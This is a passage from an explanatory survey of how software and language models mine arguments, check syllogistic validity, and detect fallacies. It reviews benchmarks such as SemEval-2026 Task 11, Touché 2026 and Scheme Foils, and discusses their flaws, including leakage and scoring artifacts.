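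Older systems did better on these essays because their developers trained them on such texts. The earliest used statistical models with hand-designed features, such as particular words. Later ones used neural networks that had already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. A 2022 system by Gaku Morio and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.85 on the student essays for the pieces of an argument and 0.56 for the links between them. These systems needed hundreds of labelled examples and learned the conventions of whoever had labelled them.

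### New topics and kinds of text

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested how well such training carries over to other datasets. They trained four models of the older type to decide whether a sentence is an argument, using 17 datasets that included medical abstracts, presidential debates and tweets. Models tested on the dataset they had trained on had an average macro-F1 of 0.79, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. On other datasets, 97% of the scores were below 0.79 and 62% were below 0.65.

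They then deleted punctuation and words such as "because", "against" and "the", which removed about half of each sentence. One student's sentence became "increase routes people transport easily". For three of the four models, average scores across datasets hardly changed. These models had apparently learned which topics came up in arguments and made little use of the words that connect a reason to a claim. The datasets also define "argument" differently, so some apparent errors are disagreements between annotators.

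The Touché competition *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026) tested newer systems on the same problem. It gave teams ten of these datasets for training and ranked their systems on 340 new sentences from Twitter. Each sentence had three labels, one under each of three datasets' guidelines, and the ranking used the average macro-F1.

| System | Ten familiar datasets | New sentences |
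|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extracted context | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-27B with refined instructions | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the datasets | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on the datasets | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Of the eight entries, Mistral-7B had the best score on the familiar datasets and the worst on the new sentences. Anyone choosing a system by its published benchmark score could pick one that does poorly on new text. GPT-5.2 did best on the new sentences, but its scores on the familiar datasets ranged from 0.91 for posts on a debate website to 0.48 for company earnings calls. The competition covered only the first step of argument mining, and all the new sentences came from one platform.

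### Reconstructing moral arguments

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test of how well models reconstruct arguments. The researchers used a language model to extract arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on ethical theories, and experts rejected about a third of the arguments as flawed. The model being tested gets a passage with either the argument's premises or its conclusion, and has to supply the other.

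One argument concerns a machine that guarantees its user maximum pleasure and no pain. If only pleasure and pain mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational, but refusing it is not irrational. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing valuable in itself.

Another language model compared each answer with the reference and calculated F1. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, and all of them recovered premises better than conclusions. To check whether poor reasoning caused the low scores, Kierans and colleagues read one model's written reasoning and found other causes. Models often listed several possible conclusions when the reference had one. If one of four is right, recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, so F1 is 0.4. Models also split a reference claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves, which could score zero.

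The researchers then changed the task for five newer models:

- **Number of answers:** Telling models how many premises to list raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.51 to 0.66 on those questions, and other models gained similar amounts. Asking for only the single most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1 to 0.67 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.20.
- **Explanation of the task:** A short explanation of what counts as an argument raised three models by 0.07 to 0.11 when the question also named the ethical theory. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve.
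- **No passage:** Removing the source passage from the questions about conclusions barely hurt the models, and it often helped.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that the format caused much of the low scoring. The explanation of the task supports this conclusion, since it revealed nothing about the answers. The hint about the number of premises is weaker evidence, because counting an argument's premises is part of reconstructing it, and nobody can supply that number for a new comment.

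Even without the passage, the models could apparently rebuild these arguments from the premises and what they had learned in training, because the arguments are famous. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would reconstruct the argument in a stranger's comment about Mill Lane. The scores are also hard to interpret because no people took the test, and the scoring model's ratings agreed only moderately with a human rater's (a kappa of 0.52).

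### How errors spread and how to catch them

Every later verdict depends on the reconstruction. If each of the four steps were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, only about 66% of reconstructions would be entirely correct, so even a flawless logic checker would be checking the wrong argument about a third of the time.

Ryu and colleagues applied the reconstruction engine from *ReviewScore* to a wider range of arguments and measured how often it made such errors. It misstated premises in 44% of reconstructions, for example by turning "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" into "all medicines reduce cold symptoms". It added unnecessary premises in 48% and left out essential ones in 20%. Yet every reconstruction was valid, because the engine kept revising until the conclusion followed from the premises. The validity of a reconstruction may therefore be due more to the software's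 revisions than to the author's reasoning.

Their own engine also checks for accuracy, completeness and unnecessary premises. It checks for fallacies before reconstructing the argument, since a fallacious argument needs different treatment. This order gives errors another way to spread. If the software wrongly labels the Mill Lane comment a hasty generalization, it may supply the general rule as the missing premise, and the reconstruction will then seem to confirm the fallacy.

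Users can catch many of these errors by reading the reconstruction next to the original text. For the Mill Lane comment, they might find:

| Error in the reconstruction | False verdict it could cause | Sign in the original comment |
|---|---|---|
| The commenter believes that the closure will clean up the air | The commenter is inconsistent | "Some people say" comes before the claim |
| Every closure ruins every shop on the street | The argument has an absurd premise | The comment doesn't contain "every" or "ruins" |
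| The bakery's losses are missing | The conclusion has no support | A whole sentence has no counterpart in the reconstruction |
| The conclusion is that cars don't pollute | The premises are irrelevant | The commenter never says this |

This is easier if the software marks the premises it added, as Pirozelli and colleagues do by showing them in gray. Comparing the premises with the text can't show whether the commenter meant the general rule or the comparison between streets, because both fit. The user can ask the commenter, or have the software judge both versions and see whether the verdict changes.

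## Checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises

Once a program has an argument's premises and conclusion, the strictest test it can apply is validity. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give two examples in which validity and common sense pull apart:

> All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

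> All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

The rose argument is invalid, although its conclusion is true. If we replace roses with cows, the premises are still true but the conclusion is false, so premises of this form can't guarantee the conclusion. The whale argument is valid, like the earlier one about golden toasters, although its conclusion is absurd. Its premise about mammals is false.

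Both arguments are syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion that together relate three categories. Logicians have long known which forms of syllogism are valid, so researchers can test a machine judge on them without relying on human ratings.

### The content effect

The content effect is the influence of a conclusion's believability on judgments of whether it follows. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) demonstrated it with 24 students. Each student read four short passages and decided whether a conclusion necessarily followed, assuming that everything in the passage was true. In one set of premises, nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe, but not that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which everybody knows is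 true.

The students accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 46% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. One explanation, which *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* calls selective scrutiny, is that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason carefully only about unbelievable ones.

Language models make the same kind of error. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new syllogisms to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5. People and models alike did better when believability pointed to the right answer. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in newer models, with and without written reasoning before the answer.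 The table compares one of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with the students of 1983:

| Correct verdicts (%) | Students | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 100 | 99 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, believable | 8 | 68 | 87 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 92 | 98 | 100 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues average how much better the model does on valid arguments when the conclusion is believable and how much better it does on invalid arguments when the conclusion is unbelievable. The average is 35 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B when it answers directly and about 10 when it reasons first. The same calculation gives 65 for the students, but the comparison with the model is rough because the students saw only two forms of syllogism, and the invalid one was tempting to accept.

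Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models, which represent text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers over the syllogisms a model labeled valid and subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid, which gave a "direction" for validity. They computed a truth direction the same way, from single statements the model labeled true or false. The two directions were similar, at 0.53 to 0.64, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Adding the truth direction to a model's internal numbers could flip its verdict on validity. The models apparently do not fully distinguish validity from truth.

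### What explicit reasoning changes

Much of the recent improvement comes from models that reason at length before they answer. In *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,000 Japanese syllogisms that, like the whale argument, are valid but have conclusions that contradict common beliefs. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, got 99.7% right, and the older GPT-4o got about 80%. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-5-nano, which scored 98.8% with a medium amount of reasoning and 69.2% with the minimum.

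The researchers then retested GPT-4o on 100 syllogisms it had got wrong. It got only 5 right when they repeated the original question, but 87 when they asked it to work step by step. It got 65 right when they worded the request politely, which is harder to explain.

Every syllogism in BIS Reasoning 1.0 is valid, which is a serious limitation because a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. A high score may mean that a model ignores believability, or only that it readily accepts conclusions. The Qwen2.5-32B results support the first explanation, because reasoning made that model more accurate on invalid arguments as well.

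Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, some with invented words such as "blargs" in place of real categories. Average accuracy was 81.7%, but six models exceeded 95% and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Twelve of the models did better when validity and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 points across all 14 models but was under 2 points for the four most accurate.

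The average probably overstates the content effect. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, so most arguments in the "agree" group are invalid and most in the "conflict" group are valid. Given their totals, a program that called every argument invalid would show a gap of 52 points without using the content. Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the largest gap (47 points), recognized only 16% of the valid arguments, so its main problem may be a general tendency to call arguments invalid.

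In the same study, telling models to think step by step made no significant difference. But the instructions also required a one-word reply, "correct" or "incorrect", so models that don't reason on their own before replying had nowhere to write the steps. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the others.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, devoted its Task 11 in 2026 to the content effect. The organizers released 960 English syllogisms for training, with 234 to 246 in each of the four combinations of validity and believability, and tested the entries on 191 more. They combined accuracy and the content effect, both in percentage points, into one score:

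score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with 96% accuracy and a content effect of 2 scores 96 / (1 + ln 3) = 96 / 2.10, or about 46. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on syllogisms with abstract placeholders instead of real categories. It had 96.3% accuracy and a content effect of 2.15, for a score of 44.9.

The task defines the content effect more broadly than Bertolazzi and colleagues do. It averages the accuracy gaps between believable and unbelievable arguments with those between valid and invalid ones, ignoring the sign of each gap. A system that tends to answer "invalid" therefore gets a high content effect even if believability doesn't influence its answers.

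The score also punishes small numbers of errors severely. Each of the four groups in the test has about 48 syllogisms. One error lowers accuracy in its group by about 2 points, which produces a content effect of about 1 and cuts the score from 100 to 58. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what to expect from a system with no bias at all. If its accuracy is *a* in every group and each group has *N* syllogisms, chance alone produces an average content effect of about

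200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*))

With 98% accuracy and 48 syllogisms per group, chance alone produces an average content effect of 2.3, which lowers the score to about 45. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four entries in the English validity test had a content effect too large for chance to explain.

Two teams scored 100, and neither let a language model decide whether an argument was valid. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Gemini 3 Flash only to rewrite each syllogism in a standard form with letters for the categories. Ordinary code then looked up the form in a list. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also extracted the form and looked it up.

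The list is short because each sentence in a syllogism has one of four forms: all S are P, no S are P, some S are P, or some S are not P. Three sentences allow 64 combinations. The category that the premises share can occupy four different arrangements of positions, for a total of 256 forms. Only 24 are valid, on the traditional assumption that every category has members. With letters for the categories, the two opening examples look like this:

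| | Whale argument | Rose argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | All M are P (mammals walk) | All P are M (flowers need water) |
| Premise | All S are M (whales are mammals) | All S are M (roses need water) |
| Conclusion | All S are P (whales walk) | All S are P (roses are flowers) |
| On the list of valid forms? | Yes | No |

The lookup cannot have a content effect, because the words "whale" and "rose" are gone by then. Believability can still distort the rewriting.

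When Muhamad and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash for a direct verdict, it got 98.4% of the test right but scored only about 46. It lost the other 54 points on just three or four syllogisms, so direct judgment by a good model is much better than the score suggests. The lookup method's accuracy on validity fell from 100% to 90.6% when the organizers made the test harder by adding irrelevant sentences and using twelve languages. Comments and essays contain far more irrelevant material than these test items.

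### Translating arguments into logic

The list covers only syllogisms. An argument with five premises, or with words such as "if" and "unless", needs a more general method with two stages. First, a language model translates each sentence into formal logic. Then a prover, a program that applies the rules of logic mechanically, tests whether the conclusion follows. The usual test is to assume that the premises are true and the conclusion false, and to look for a contradiction. For the whale argument, the prover would receive:

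1. ∀*x* (Mammal(*x*) → Walks(*x*)): every mammal walks.
2. ∀*x* (Whale(*x*) → Mammal(*x*)): every whale is a mammal.
3. ∃*x* (Whale(*x*) ∧ ¬Walks(*x*)): some whale does not walk.

Line 3 denies the conclusion by supposing that some whale doesn't walk. That whale is a mammal by line 2, so it walks by line 1. This contradiction shows that the argument is valid. The same procedure produces no contradiction for the rose argument, because its premises allow for a rose that needs water and isn't a flower.

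A prover helps weak models most. Kartáč and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3 4B, on 500 of the training syllogisms. It got 84% right when it judged them directly and 96% right when it only translated them for a prover. When it had to judge the finished translations without a prover, it got 79%. Small models are apparently better at translating arguments than at reasoning about them. Training on logical notation doesn't replace a prover, since the best small model in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) scored only 27.8 without one.

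The prover checks the logic exactly, but the translation it receives can be wrong. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo used language models, mostly Llama 4 Maverick, to translate the arguments and a prover called Z3 to check them. On its own, this pipeline got only 74.7% of the 960 syllogisms right, while a simple vote among five combinations of models and instructions got 93.4%. The pipeline correctly classified 97.6% of the invalid arguments but only 52.2% of the valid ones.

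The pipeline rejects valid arguments more often than it accepts invalid ones because misreading one premise can make a valid argument invalid, while a similar mistake in an invalid argument usually leaves it invalid. For example, one argument began "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass. The pipeline apparently treated this as "no humans are made of glass". The conclusion didn't follow from the altered premise, so the prover correctly rejected the altered argument, even though the original was valid. Such a tool is therefore more reliable when it reports that a conclusion follows than when it reports that it doesn't.

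These results also show that the competition's measure of content effect is flawed, because it counts errors unrelated to content. The pipeline had a content effect of 26, yet believability changed its accuracy by only about 3 points on valid arguments and 1 point on invalid ones. Nearly all of the 26 came from the pipeline rejecting valid arguments, whatever they were about.

Akinfaderin and Diallo got better results from the prover by using it only when the five votes split three to two, which happened for 76 syllogisms. The prover reversed the majority verdict on 30 of them, correctly on 19 and wrongly on 11, all of which were valid arguments it rejected. Overall accuracy rose to 94.3%.

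Some sentences have more than one correct translation into logic. Kartáč and colleagues discuss an argument with the premise "It is not true that any flower is a plant". Given that all roses are flowers, the conclusion that some roses are not plants follows if the premise means that no flower is a plant, but not if it means only that some flowers are not plants. Their system used the weaker reading and the organizers used the stronger one, so the system lost a point for a defensible translation. They also found ten arguments in the training data that the organizers had labelled wrongly, so reference answers need checking even in logic.

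### What a passed proof certifies

A worse problem arises when a model supplies the premises as well as the translation. In *ForEx*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 models and model variants name the fallacies in 107 statements about climate change and explain their choices. Software then translated each explanation into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

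One statement was that very strange things are happening on Earth right now. A model might call this a faulty generalization because it draws a broad conclusion from vague evidence. The Lean version contains a rule that a claim is a faulty generalization if its evidence is vague, it is unspecific and it draws a broad conclusion. It also includes the assumption that the statement meets all three conditions, and Lean confirms that the label follows. But Lean would also confirm the label for "water boils at 100°C at sea level" if somebody assumed that this claim met the same conditions.

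For most models, more than 90% of the labels had an explanation that passed the check after up to four rounds of automatic code repair. Only about 20% of the labels both passed and matched the human annotation. Since almost everything passed, passing is little evidence that a label is right. Huang and colleagues say that a pass shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises in the translation.

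However, the 20% is not a fair measure of the models' accuracy, because models could give up to three labels per statement, while most statements had only one human label to match. Some human labels also look wrong. For example, annotators marked a sentence about falling US emissions as an ad hominem, although it attacks nobody.

Computer-checked reasoning is well established in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still have to confirm that the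 formal statement expresses the hypothesis, but the definitions are precise and the computer checks everything else.

### Why most everyday arguments are invalid

Policy arguments lack such definitions, and most of them would be invalid even with a perfect translation. Consider an invented example:

> The town should lower the speed limit on Station Road to 20 mph, because pedestrians are less likely to die when slower cars hit them.

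The premise is about deaths and the conclusion is about what the town should do. The premise could be true and the conclusion false, for instance if nobody ever walks along Station Road. As with the Mill Lane comment, a program could fill the gap with at least two different premises:

- **A strong premise:** The town should do whatever makes pedestrians less likely to die. The conclusion now follows, but so does a speed limit of 5 mph, and hardly anyone would accept that.
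- **A modest premise:** The town should lower a speed limit if the benefits outweigh the costs. This is easier to accept, but the conclusion follows only if the benefits on Station Road do outweigh the costs, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Given the modest premise and the claim about costs, a prover would confirm that the conclusion follows, but the disagreement would remain. Stating the claim about costs shows where evidence is needed, but the prover can't supply that evidence.

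Validity also fits such arguments badly because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after we add more. The case for 20 mph is defeasible, like Lind's argument, and could fail if a traffic study found that drivers would avoid Station Road by cutting past a primary school. People who argue for the lower limit usually know this and are offering a good reason rather than claiming a proof.

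A validity checker would therefore correctly classify the argument as invalid, but it would classify it the same way if the reason for the lower limit were the mayor's horoscope. The two arguments differ in strength, which has to be measured with other tests.

The checker is more useful when someone claims that a conclusion follows strictly from its premises. Suppose an opponent argues that the town's rules forbid limits below 30 mph on main roads, that Station Road is a main road, and that a 20 mph limit there would therefore break the rules. This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute what the rules say or whether Station Road is a main road.

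## Detecting fallacies without flagging good arguments

A validity checker rejects both climate arguments, but a fallacy detector should flag the appeal to Max Hall, the talk-show host, and pass the appeal to Anna Lind, the climatologist.

A fallacy detector has to decide whether an argument is fallacious (detection) and name the fallacy (classification). A program can be good at classification but bad at detection. If it has learned only that phrases like "the climatologist says" go with the label "appeal to authority", it will name Hall's fallacy correctly but wrongly give Lind's argument the same label.

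Programs seem to be better at naming fallacies than at detecting them. When Singh and colleagues' ModernBERT classifier got a fallacious comment wrong, it labelled the comment "none" in 76.9% of cases and picked the wrong fallacy in the rest. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on US presidential debates. The best text-only systems reached an F1 of 0.34 for detection and 0.49 for naming one of six fallacies, even though six options leave more room for error than two.

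### How researchers built the datasets

What a detector learns depends on where its examples came from. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024), in *CoCoLoFa*, compare their own dataset with earlier ones:

| Dataset | Source of the texts | Fallacy types | Texts | Of these, non-fallacious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario (2017) | players of a game about arguing | 5 | 1,338 | 429 |
| Reddit corpus (2021) | comments on Reddit | 8 | 3,358 | 1,650 |
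| LOGIC (2022) | quiz questions | 13 | 2,449 | 0 |
| CoCoLoFa (2024) | crowd workers' comments on news articles | 8 | 7,706 | 3,130 |

The LOGIC dataset comes from educational websites such as Quizizz and study.com, so its fallacies are short and clear. All its examples are fallacies, so a program could get perfect recall by flagging every text. Its labels are also broad. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) found slippery slopes labeled "hasty generalization".

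The Reddit corpus is closer to real debate. Saumya Sahai and colleagues built it from labels that Reddit users had already given to comments. *MAFALDA* (2023) relabels 200 texts from earlier datasets using one combined list of fallacies. A text can have several labels, and annotators had to justify each one. Some annotators needed four hours for 20 texts.

For CoCoLoFa, Yeh and colleagues asked crowd workers to write fallacies instead of looking for them. Each worker read a news article, received a fallacy and its definition, and drafted a comment containing that fallacy. GPT-4 then suggested improvements, which workers followed completely in only 3% of comments. Other workers had to write comments without a fallacy. Each comment's label is therefore based on what the worker was told to write, and no judge decided whether the comment fit it.

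To check the labels, Yeh and colleagues paid two linguists to judge 237 of the comments. The linguists agreed well on some fallacies, with a kappa of 0.74 for the appeal to worse problems ("why worry about litter when people are starving?"), but kappa was only 0.28 for whether a comment was free of fallacies. They mostly disagreed about whether there was a fallacy at all, so experts, like programs, have trouble detecting fallacies.

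### What the non-fallacious texts contain

A detector's false-positive rate depends on which non-fallacious texts researchers test it on. Singh and colleagues had two annotators read 183 texts that four of the datasets count as non-fallacious. The annotators looked for arguments like Lind's, which use the same scheme as one of the fallacies but use it correctly.

| Dataset | Texts read | Correct use of a fallacy's scheme | Other arguments | Not an argument |
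|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit corpus | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |

Only the three texts in the third column test whether a detector can tell a good appeal to an expert from a bad one. It can classify the other 180 correctly just by checking that they contain none of the patterns on its list, such as an appeal to an expert or a slippery slope. Many of those 180 are fragments, questions or off-topic remarks. The samples are small, but even among 25 texts that Singh and colleagues had picked out by hand, the annotators confirmed only 10 more such examples.

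CoCoLoFa has a related problem, which is that some comments labeled as fallacies are good arguments. The linguists found 12 comments, about 5% of those they read, in which a worker had tried to write a fallacy but used the argument scheme properly. Yeh and colleagues accepted this because checking every comment against critical questions would have cost too much. A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns to flag some good arguments.

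### Touché 2026

The Touché competition's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) tried to make detection harder by selecting non-fallacious comments from the Reddit corpus that resemble a particular fallacy, such as legitimate appeals to an authority. Teams could enter systems that detect fallacies, name them, or do both.

Reddit comments often make little sense alone, so the organizers had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite them in two versions. The first adds the context readers need from the thread's title and the previous comment. For the second, the model was given the correct label and rewrote the first version further. If the label was a fallacy, the model had to make the bad reasoning "more explicit and central" (Touché, 2026).

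In one example, a commenter has given up on Hondas because two of them broke down. In the first version, the commenter concludes that "the whole Honda brand is overrated". In the second, the commenter calls the two breakdowns "all the proof anyone needs" and says every Honda ever made is just as bad. The second argument is worse, and it also contains phrases that make the fallacy obvious.

The official results, which Touché (2026) lists as macro-F1 scores, show how much this helped:

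| Detection system | Self-contained version | Version written with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best ranked system | 0.807 | 0.957 |
| UZHCL team | 0.751 | 0.944 |
| RoBERTa, Veritas team | 0.737 | 0.927 |
| Weighted word counts | not entered | 0.884 |

The word-count system looks at which words a text contains and ignores their order, so it can't follow an argument. It still beat every system that worked on the self-contained version. This is a sign of leakage, the presence of information about the answers in the test material. The rewriting model exaggerated the reasoning in only one of the two groups of texts, so a system could learn to recognize the exaggeration. Real commenters don't know which label their comment will get, so their comments don't contain this clue.

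The second version does not seem to have made good and bad arguments easier to tell apart, since that should have led to fewer mistakes. Singh and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa but not on either version. It wrongly flagged 26.2% of the non-fallacious arguments in the self-contained version and 36.6% of the same arguments in the second version. The high scores in the competition probably depended on training with texts by the same rewriting model, and 0.807 is the better guide to what detectors can do.

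Naming a fallacy was again easier than detecting one. On the self-contained version, the UZHCL team scored 0.859 for choosing among eight fallacies and 0.751 for deciding whether there was one.

The look-alikes at Touché were harder than ordinary comments, but most were probably not as close to a fallacy as Lind's argument is to Hall's. When the CoCoLoFa classifier wrongly flagged a look-alike, it named the fallacy the argument was meant to resemble only 15% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking at random from eight types.

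### Scheme Foils

In September 2026 Singh and colleagues released Scheme Foils, a set of arguments that use a fallacy's scheme without committing the fallacy. They started from fallacious comments and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two new arguments for each one, on the same topic, in the same casual style and at about the same length. A matched foil uses the same scheme correctly to reach the same conclusion. A wrong-scheme foil uses the scheme of a different fallacy, again correctly. With the climate example, a set might look like this:

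| | Argument | Correct label | Label from a program that only recognizes schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Humans are causing the warming, because the talk-show host Max Hall says so. | appeal to authority | appeal to authority |
| Matched foil | Humans are causing the warming, because the climatologist Anna Lind says so. | none | appeal to authority |
| Wrong-scheme foil | The warming is worldwide, because thousands of weather stations on every continent have recorded it. | none | hasty generalization |

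Another language model, DeepSeek, removed foils that didn't follow their intended scheme or that changed the conclusion. This left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme foils based on CoCoLoFa.

The ModernBERT classifier wrongly flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own non-fallacious comments but 58.9% of the matched foils. It had apparently learned to recognize which scheme an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it well. The wrong-scheme foils make it unlikely that the error rate rose because foils are harder in general or because the classifier tends to flag text written by a language model. They came from the same model and are just as polished, and the classifier gave 85.9% of them the label of the scheme they used and only 0.4% the label of the original fallacy. A general tendency to flag machine-written text would not match labels to schemes so consistently.

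The effect isn't due to moving from one dataset to another either. When Singh and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on Reddit material alone, the rate rose even more, from 5.7% on the corpus's own non-fallacious comments to 62.0% on the foils. The effect was much weaker for some fallacies than for others, and weakest for the appeal to nature, possibly because the word "natural" is a strong cue whatever the scheme.

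The argument depends on the foils being free of fallacies, so three student volunteers checked 72 of the matched foils. They saw the scheme and its critical question, but not the classifier's answers. By majority vote, they accepted 67 (93%) as free of fallacies. They also judged eight real fallacies hidden among the foils, and each volunteer caught at least six. The classifier had flagged 30 (57%) of the 53 accepted foils from CoCoLoFa, so foils that contain fallacies explain very little of the rise.

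The classifier flagged 93.5% of the wrong-scheme foils, far more than of the matched foils. Some of those flags must have been correct, because a separate panel accepted only 31 of 40 wrong-scheme foils. The instructions may also explain part of the gap, because they told Gemini to make the new scheme recognizable to readers but didn't ask for this in the matched foils. Still, it is hard to see how these differences could produce a ratio of 85.9 to 0.4 if the classifier judged how well each scheme was used.

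Singh and colleagues also checked the 13 correct uses of a fallacy's scheme that their annotators had found in the original datasets. No language model had written these texts for the study. The classifier flagged 7 of them, compared with 21 of 110 other arguments and 5 of 85 texts that weren't arguments. Thirteen texts are too few for a precise rate, but the pattern is the same.

### Language models and the yes/no question

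Large language models don't need training on these datasets, so they might avoid the problem. Singh and colleagues gave three of them the CoCoLoFa comments and foils. They first asked each model to name the fallacy or answer "none", then asked only whether the argument commits a fallacy. The last column shows how many percentage points more often each model, when given the second prompt, flagged the matched foils than the ordinary non-fallacious comments.

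| Detector | Ordinary comments wrongly flagged, naming | Matched foils wrongly flagged, naming | Difference with a yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 |

When they had to name a fallacy, both Claude models flagged the foils more often than the ordinary comments, but the gap was much smaller than ModernBERT's. Qwen showed no gap. Even so, Qwen and both Claude models labelled wrong-scheme foils by the scheme the foils used far more often than by the original fallacy, with differences of 70 to 86 points.

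With the yes/no question, the gap reversed for both Claude models, and Qwen also flagged the foils less often. Singh and colleagues think that a list of fallacy names leads a model to pick one as soon as it recognizes a scheme. Some of the models' "false" positives on the ordinary comments may be correct, because the two linguists often disagreed with CoCoLoFa about which comments were free of fallacies.

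The reversal weakens any claim that language models can't tell good uses of a scheme from bad ones. It suggests asking a model whether there is a fallacy before asking which one. But the test included only material meant to be non-fallacious, so a model that never flagged anything would have received a perfect score. The test therefore can't show how many real fallacies a model would catch with either question.

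Singh and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in all three language models. Such reasoning greatly reduced errors on syllogisms, so models that use it may do better here too. The 58.9% rate on constructed arguments also depends on how they were constructed, so it is not an estimate of how often a detector would be wrong on a real website.

### How often a flag would be right

As in the earlier example of 1,000 arguments, a smaller share of a detector's flags are right when fallacies are rare. The best system on Touché's self-contained texts caught 78.3% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 16.9% of the other arguments. About half of the test arguments were fallacious, so 82% of the system's flags were right.

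Now suppose the same system reads 1,000 comments on a website where one in ten is fallacious. It correctly flags about 78 of the 100 fallacious comments. It also flags 16.9% of the other 900, which is about 152. Only 78 of the 230 flags are right, or 34%. In general, if *p* is the share of comments that are fallacious, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

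*pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

| Share of comments that are fallacious | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 20% |

The calculation assumes that both error rates stay the same outside the competition, but they may not. The organizers deliberately chose non-fallacious arguments that resemble fallacies, so ordinary comments could produce fewer false alarms, while unedited comments could be harder to understand. The test set was also small. Its scores imply that the system flagged 20 of 118 non-fallacious arguments, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 25%. If one comment in ten is fallacious, between 26% and 44% of flags would be correct.

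For nine in ten flags to be correct at the same recall, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1%. A website could instead show only the flags with the highest confidence scores, but it would then miss more fallacies.

Detectors did similarly poorly on real comments. Yeh and colleagues had one of their linguists label 500 comments from the *New York Times*, then tested several detectors against those labels. GPT-4o, given no examples in its instructions, caught 84% of the comments that contained one of CoCoLoFa's eight fallacies, but only 21% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 0.34. Including other fallacies the linguist had found, such as ad hominem attacks, raised the share of correct flags to 52%. The number of false positives therefore depends on which fallacies are counted, as well as on the detector.

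### Asking the critical questions

If detectors fail because they stop at recognizing an argument's scheme, the obvious remedy is to make them check the scheme's critical questions too. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) had already noticed the failure in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*. They wrote a fallacious and a non-fallacious argument for each of seven schemes, and existing detectors struggled to tell them apart.

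Two years later, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence proposed a two-step system in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (2025). One model identifies the argument's scheme, which determines the questions to ask, and another answers each question with yes or no. A bad answer marks the argument as suspect and gives the reason. For Hall's argument, the user would learn that the source isn't an expert, which is more useful than the words "appeal to authority".

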